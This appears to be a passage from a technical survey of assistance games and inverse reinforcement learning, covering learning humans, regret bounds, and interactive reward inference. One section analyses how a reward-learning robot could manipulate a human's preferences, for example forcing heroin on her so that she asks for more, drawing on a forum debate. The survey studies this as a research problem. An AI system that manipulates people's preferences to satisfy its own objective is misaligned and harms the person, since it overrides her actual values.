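Milli and Dragan suggest focusing on the human instead, by building simpler robots that are easier to teach. Designers can also train the teacher. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) reports a study with 20 novices that used augmented reality to train people to give better demonstrations. Robots taught by trained people had success rates 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks and 55 points higher at a longer task than robots taught by untrained people. Two months later, without further practice,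 the trained people still had an advantage of 24 to 39 points on tasks they hadn't seen. These robots learned to act from the demonstrations without inferring a reward function, so the size of the benefit may differ for IRL.

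## Humans who are still learning or whose aims differ from the robot's

The Q-value model assumes that the human knows what she wants, knows the robot's plan and wants the same thing as the robot. When any of these assumptions fails, the robot needs another way to interpret her actions.

### A human who doesn't yet know what she wants

Suppose a woman is trying out ways to arrange her desk, and a robot moves things for her. Each day she asks for an arrangement, the robot sets up that one or a different one, and she finds out how well it suits her. The robot hears her requests but never learns how much she liked the result. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this problem in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019). A multi-armed bandit is a game in which a player repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know at the start.

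If the person already knows which option she likes best and only occasionally asks for another by mistake, the robot can choose the one she has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected total number of mistakes the robot makes then stays below a fixed limit, however long it works for her.

The same robot can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose the old arrangement is always worth 0.5 to her, while a new one is worth 1 on 80% of days and 0 on the rest. She tries the new one first, then always asks for the arrangement with the best average so far. If the first day goes badly, which happens 20% of the time, the new arrangement averages 0 and she goes back to the old one. Soon most of the requests the robot has seen are for the old arrangement. It treats each one as separate evidence of what she likes, although they all result from one bad day,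 so it keeps providing the old arrangement. The pair lose an average of 0.3 a day from then on.

A better robot tries every arrangement occasionally, but less and less often over time, and otherwise uses the one the person has requested most. Chan and colleagues proved that the average loss then shrinks to zero, as long as the person most often requests the arrangement with the best average result so far.

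A person who learns poorly alone can be easier for a robot to help than one who learns well. Suppose each option either works or fails when tried, and a person follows win-stay, lose-shift: she asks for the same option again if it just worked and for a different one at random if it didn't. Alone, she never settles on the best option. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last option worked, so it can run the best known bandit strategy as if it received the rewards itself.

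Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated humans, who had 50 rounds and four options that paid 0 or 1. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of human and then tried it with the others. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help, for robots with three different assumptions:

| How she chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot thinks she already knows but slips | Robot thinks she usually picks the best average so far |
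|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Each option as often as she thinks it is the best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Options that could still turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Nearly optimal (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Treating a learner as a noisy expert was worse than giving no help in four of the five cases. The last row, for the nearly optimal learner, is negative even with the right model because she hardly needs help and the robot's training was only approximate. In the last column, a robot trained for one simple kind of learner helped all the others except the nearly optimal one, which is encouraging for a designer who doesn't know how people learn.

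With three of these five learners, the noisy-expert assumption also left the robot with a worse estimate of the rewards after watching five choices than before seeing any.

All these learners have fixed policies by the change-the-plan test, so the robot can still solve a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes both $\theta$ and what the human has learned so far. The robot's actions also affect what she learns. In one version of the game, the robot moved first and could either choose an option itself or let her choose. The trained robot began by trying all the options so she could see what they were like. Then it let her choose for a while, and finally it kept to the option she seemed to prefer.

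### What a change of behaviour reveals

An observer can sometimes learn more from watching a learner than from watching an expert. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example of a machine with one button for an apple and another for a banana. With probability $\varepsilon$, the machine delivers the other fruit.

Suppose the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1, and she is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, an expert presses the better button 96% of the time, so her choices are very informative. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the buttons are equally good, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she likes.

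A beginner who judges each button by the last fruit it gave her is informative in both cases. After a first press that gives an apple, she presses the same button again 88% of the time if she likes apples and 12% if she likes bananas. An observer who knows how she learns can infer her preference from whether she repeats her choice.

To use this kind of evidence, Giles and Chan's observer simulates a separate learner for each candidate $\theta$:

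1. Start every simulated learner with the same knowledge.
2. When the real person acts, multiply the belief in each $\theta$ by the probability that its simulated learner would have acted that way.
3. Fill in the rewards she would have received under each $\theta$, and let each simulated learner learn from them.
4. Repeat for the next demonstration.

The experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with slippery ground and 25 possible reward functions, so the observer initially gave the true one a probability of 4%. When the observer mistook a learner for a noisy expert, or a noisy expert for a learner, 181 demonstrations raised this probability only slightly. An observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning but was wrong about the details often did much better. For one kind of learner, the observer still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20% under a wide range of wrong settings.

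Whether the learner or the expert taught the observer more depended on how noisy the demonstrator was. The learner was more informative when $\beta$ was 2, and the expert was more informative when $\beta$ was 10. In randomly generated problems, each of the learner's demonstrations was less informative than an expert's, but together the learner's revealed more. Giles and Chan explain that the expert's demonstrations all show the best way to behave, while the learner's show how she reacts to many different experiences.

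A designer who doesn't want to model learning can let people practise before collecting data. In the grid experiment, the observer that treated a learner as an expert did worst on the learner's earliest demonstrations and improved as the learner's behaviour settled. But neither this study nor the one by Chan and colleagues used real people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took up the problem again in 2026, with the learner described earlier.

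### Can the robot choose what she will want?

A robot's actions may influence the preferences of a person who is still forming them. Stuart_Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argues that this gives the robot a reason to manipulate her. Its score depends on the reward function it ends up inferring, so it can score higher by inferring one that is easy to satisfy. If it assumes that she is perfectly rational, it can get her to confirm such a reward function and then accept her confirmation as correct.

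The discussion below the post centered on an example in which the robot forces heroin on someone, who then asks for more. If the robot assumes she is rational, it infers that she likes heroin.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that no properly Bayesian robot would plan to do this. Such a robot treats her values as fixed before its first action, and her words as evidence about them. It would take her request for heroin at face value only if it failed to account for having caused the request, and in that case it would have no reason to cause it. Christiano could see the manipulation arising only if the designer wrote the robot's updating rule by hand or let the robot's actions determine her values.

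Another commenter, jessicata, gave a numerical example. The robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the human likes heroin. Receiving it would be worth 5 to her if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. The robot also believes that she will answer truthfully 80% of the time, whether or not she has taken the drug. Giving her heroin has an expected value of $0.4 \times 5 - 0.6 \times 5 = -1$, so the robot doesn't do it. If someone else drugged her and she then asked for more, the robot would mistakenly raise its estimate of the chance that she likes heroin to 73%, but it wouldn't have planned to mislead itself this way.

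The result changes if the robot uses one model to predict her words and another to interpret them. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that she will ask for more, but the second still rates her request as 80% reliable. The robot then expects to reach the 73% belief, so it values giving her heroin at $0.73 \times 5 - 0.27 \times 5 = 2.3$ and gives her the drug. jessicata pointed out that nobody in the IRL literature had proposed a robot with two inconsistent models.

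Stuart_Armstrong answered that the models don't have to be inconsistent. A robot can assume that she is always rational and also predict that she will ask for more heroin, if the robot concludes that she likes heroin *when someone forces it on her*. This reward function fits everything she does.

Christiano's argument still holds for this robot, because it isn't trying to influence its own evidence. It believes from the start that forced heroin would be good for the human. But she still gets the heroin. The two sides disagreed more about the robot's incentives than about the danger of a bad human model, and Christiano conceded that it is very difficult to specify how her behaviour relates to her preferences.

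A later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, states the problem more formally. Suppose the robot can manipulate the human with its first action, and she will pursue one goal if it does and another if it doesn't. A robot that expects this can treat her as a rational person whose compound reward function is "the first goal if manipulated, the second otherwise". It can then choose whichever goal would yield more reward.

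The robot can't learn from her behaviour how to compare the two goals. Multiplying all the rewards for the first goal by 100 wouldn't change how she acts, but it would make manipulating her look far more attractive to the robot. The comparison therefore depends on the robot's prior. She could use her first action to tell the robot which goal she endorses, but only if she expects the manipulation.

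According to a comment on that post, the assistance game itself has a gap. Both players can see the whole state except $\theta$, and $\theta$ never changes, so the game cannot represent the robot changing something in the human's mind. A designer who worries about manipulation would need to add a hidden state for the human that the robot's actions can change.

### Players who don't know each other's plans

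People rarely know how a new assistant will respond to them, but they can often work with it many times. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* therefore studies a game that the same two players repeat for $T$ rounds. In each round $t$, the human sees $\theta_t$, which represents what she wants and can change from round to round. She acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

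The paper measures their success by *assistance regret*, which compares their total reward with a fraction $c$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over the same rounds:

$$\text{Regret}_c(T) = c \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^t, \pi_R^t; \theta_t).$$

Suppose the best pair would have made the right meal 900 times out of 1,000, and the actual pair made it 500 times. The regret is $900 - 500 = 400$ with $c = 1$, and about $569 - 500 = 69$ with $c = 1 - 1/e \approx 0.63$.

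The paper gives the human and the assistant one algorithm each. With $c = 1 - 1/e$, their regret grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and at that rate halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The human works out a good pair of policies, one for herself and one for the assistant, based on what she has wanted so far, and follows her own. She is meant to be predictable, so her algorithm rarely changes the pair. The assistant adapts to her by running a separate learner for each of her possible actions. Each learner finds out by trial and error which reply earns the most reward. When she takes an action, the assistant follows the learner for that action and updates only that one.

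The $3/4$ comes from combining the two. She changes her plan about $\sqrt{T}$ times. An assistant that has to keep up with $p$ changes of plan loses about $\sqrt{Tp}$, which is $T^{3/4}$ when $p = \sqrt{T}$. If she and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, she can announce a new plan through a short sequence of actions, so the assistant doesn't have to rediscover it. The regret then grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

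The difficulty of the maximum coverage problem limits fast algorithms to a fraction $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible reward in a single round, and the same limit applies to two players who learn quickly. If they could learn to earn 70%, for example, a programmer could use their play to solve problems that are almost certainly too hard for fast algorithms. The limit holds unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that fast randomised algorithms can solve.

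The bound describes a rate of growth and guarantees little over any realistic period. If each player has four actions and the bound's unstated constant is taken to be 1, the pair could earn nothing for the first few hundred billion rounds and still satisfy the bound. The paper notes that the bound's dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

This solution also changes the problem by letting the assistant see the reward after each round, which the robots in earlier sections never do. The assistant therefore needs no prior or model of the human, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that both players know the prior and that the robot updates on the human's whole policy. The assistant learns directly which replies lead to reward, without inferring $\theta$.

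The human's algorithm uses only her own past preferences and ignores how the assistant has been replying, so her policy counts as fixed under the change-the-plan test. She doesn't need to know the assistant's plan because she acts as if it will eventually learn its part of her plan. But choosing her own part requires a complicated optimisation, and the paper doesn't test whether people behave in anything like this way.

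The guarantee also requires that her preferences don't depend on earlier rounds. If an adversary could choose each new preference after seeing those rounds, the human and robot could keep doing much worse than the best fixed pair forever. In some games where she has four actions, they would lose at least 0.3 per round.

### Learning more by changing the robot's own policy

A robot can announce its plan so that the human doesn't have to guess it. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, the learner announces its policy at the start of each episode. The human then faces an ordinary planning problem, because the learner's policy is now part of her environment. For example, if the learner's job is to unlock doors, each policy gives her a different maze.

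The robot can learn more about what a person wants by changing its own policy. Suppose a woman can go to the library, the garden or the attic. If every door is open, she always goes to the library, so the robot never learns how she ranks the other two. If the robot locks the library, she goes to the garden, which shows that she prefers the garden to the attic.

The robot can measure how strong the human's preferences are by offering her choices with random outcomes. It assigns the library a value of 1 and the attic a value of 0, then offers her a choice between the garden and a corridor that leads to the library with probability $p$ and to the attic otherwise. If she chooses the garden when $p$ is 0.5, the garden is worth at least 0.5 to her, and the robot can try 0.75 next. Ten such choices narrow the value of the garden to a range of about 0.001.

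The paper proves that if the learner's policies can produce any transition probabilities, there is a single policy for which the human's best response reveals the whole reward function, up to its scale and zero point. The learner can't identify this policy in advance, because it depends on the reward function the learner is trying to find, but the learner can check any guess in one episode.

Few robots have that much control over the world, so the paper also gives a practical algorithm:

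1. Commit to a policy and observe her complete response.
2. Rule out every reward function for which that response would not have been optimal.
3. Pick one of the remaining reward functions at random.
4. Work out the best joint plan for it, and commit to the robot's half in the next episode.

The learner always acts on its current guess and never explores just to gather information. A bad guess usually puts the human in a situation where her response reveals the mistake. The learner's average regret falls to zero if this happens whenever a wrong guess leads to a bad joint plan, and if the human responds optimally and breaks ties at random.

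A noisy human makes the robot's planning harder. If she is Boltzmann-rational, there may be no single policy that is best from every starting point, so the usual method of planning backwards from the end can fail. The robot can still use Bayes' rule to estimate her reward function and her rationality parameter $\beta$ together.

In the 2021 experiments, a simulated human steered a cart around a 7 × 7 grid to collect three rewards whose locations only she knew. At each step, the learner could unlock two of the four doors around the cart. A standard IRL learner, used for comparison, saw only her responses to one randomly chosen policy. After a few episodes, the learner that kept changing its policy did much better. With a noisy human, more observations under the same policy also helped, but less than observations under new policies. The results were similar in randomly generated problems with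 200 states.

### When the robot has its own reward

All these methods assume that the human and the robot share a reward. In Malik and colleagues' planner, the robot relies on this assumption to work out the human's Q-values from the stored values of its own plans. For example, a plan worth 0.8 to the robot is also worth 0.8 to the human.

Suppose that a delivery robot and a pedestrian reach a crossing together. Whoever goes first gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the robot assumes that she shares its reward, it assigns her a reward of 1 for waiting and −1 for going first. With $\beta = 2$, it predicts that she will wait 98% of the time, when she actually goes first 98% of the time.

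A planner can fix this by storing two values for each plan, one in her reward and one in its own. It then predicts her action from

$$Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} \alpha^H_{v(a_H)}(s')\, T(s, a_H, a_R, s')$$

and ranks the plans by $\alpha^R$. But it can no longer safely discard replies that are bad for the robot. If it commits to driving on whatever she does, she may decide to wait, even though a collision would be the worst outcome for both. When the rewards are the same, the robot has no use for threats against a human who always takes her best action.

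The robot must learn the human's reward function while pursuing its own, and what it learns depends on how it behaves. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as two nested problems. Here $\theta_H$ is the parameter of the human's estimated reward function, and $\theta_R$ is a parameter that controls how the robot behaves.

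The lower level holds $\theta_R$ constant. The robot plays its half of the joint policy that $\theta_R$ and $\theta_H$ imply, she responds according to her real reward function, and the robot records what happens. It then finds the $\theta_H$ that makes the recorded behaviour most probable, with a small penalty for large parameters. The upper level adjusts $\theta_R$ so that the resulting joint policy earns the robot as much of its real reward as possible:

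$$\max_{\theta_R}\; J_R\big(\theta_R, \theta_H^*(\theta_R)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_H^*(\theta_R) = \arg\min_{\theta_H} L(\theta_R, \theta_H).$$

Here $J_R$ is the robot's expected total reward and $L$ measures how badly $\theta_H$ explains her behaviour.

Mao and colleagues tune a reward parameter for the robot, even though it already receives its own reward, so that the two halves of the learned policy always belong to the same game.

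The term $\theta_H^*(\theta_R)$ is the difficult part. If the robot becomes more cautious, the human walks differently, which changes the recorded data and therefore the best estimate of her reward function. The robot has to account for this chain of effects when it adjusts $\theta_R$. Calculating the effect exactly takes a lot of computation, so Mao and colleagues estimate it by nudging all the parameters at once in a random direction and measuring the difference. The computation per step then grows linearly with the length of the interaction instead of quadratically.

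They prove that after $K$ rounds of adjustment, the average squared slope of the upper-level objective is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The method therefore approaches a point where small changes to $\theta_R$ no longer help, though a very different $\theta_R$ might be better. If her reward is a weighted sum of known features, the gap in reward earned between the learned copy of her policy and her real policy shrinks as $1/\sqrt[4]{K}$.

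The formulas behind these results use a narrower model than the problem requires. Mao and colleagues say that each player maximises its own reward, but their derivation gives both players a single noisy policy that favours a high *sum* of the two rewards. At the crossing above, the sum is zero whoever goes first, so this policy would make the two outcomes equally likely, although she clearly wants to go first.

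They tested the method in four simulations: a game in which two agents hide their target from an adversary, a StarCraft battle with two allied units, a robot and a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and an attack on a computer network. The table gives the learner's total reward:

| Simulation | Both reward functions known | Mao and colleagues' method | Assumes a shared reward | Sees responses to the starting policy only |
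|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden target | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crosswalk | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network attack | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The method came within 5% of the first column in every simulation. The shared-reward method from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* matched it only in StarCraft, where the two units actually share a reward.

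The best scores in this table are those closest to the first column, which aren't always the highest. Mao and colleagues computed both players' policies from the learned reward functions, so the learner never played against its real opponent in these tests. In the hidden-target game, two methods that modeled the adversary incorrectly scored higher than a learner with full information.

At the crosswalk, collisions first rose as both walkers got better at heading for their goals, then fell as the learned reward functions began to reflect the walkers' need to avoid each other. The pedestrian was also simulated, and the robot could see the whole scene. Mao and colleagues leave partial views of the scene to later work.
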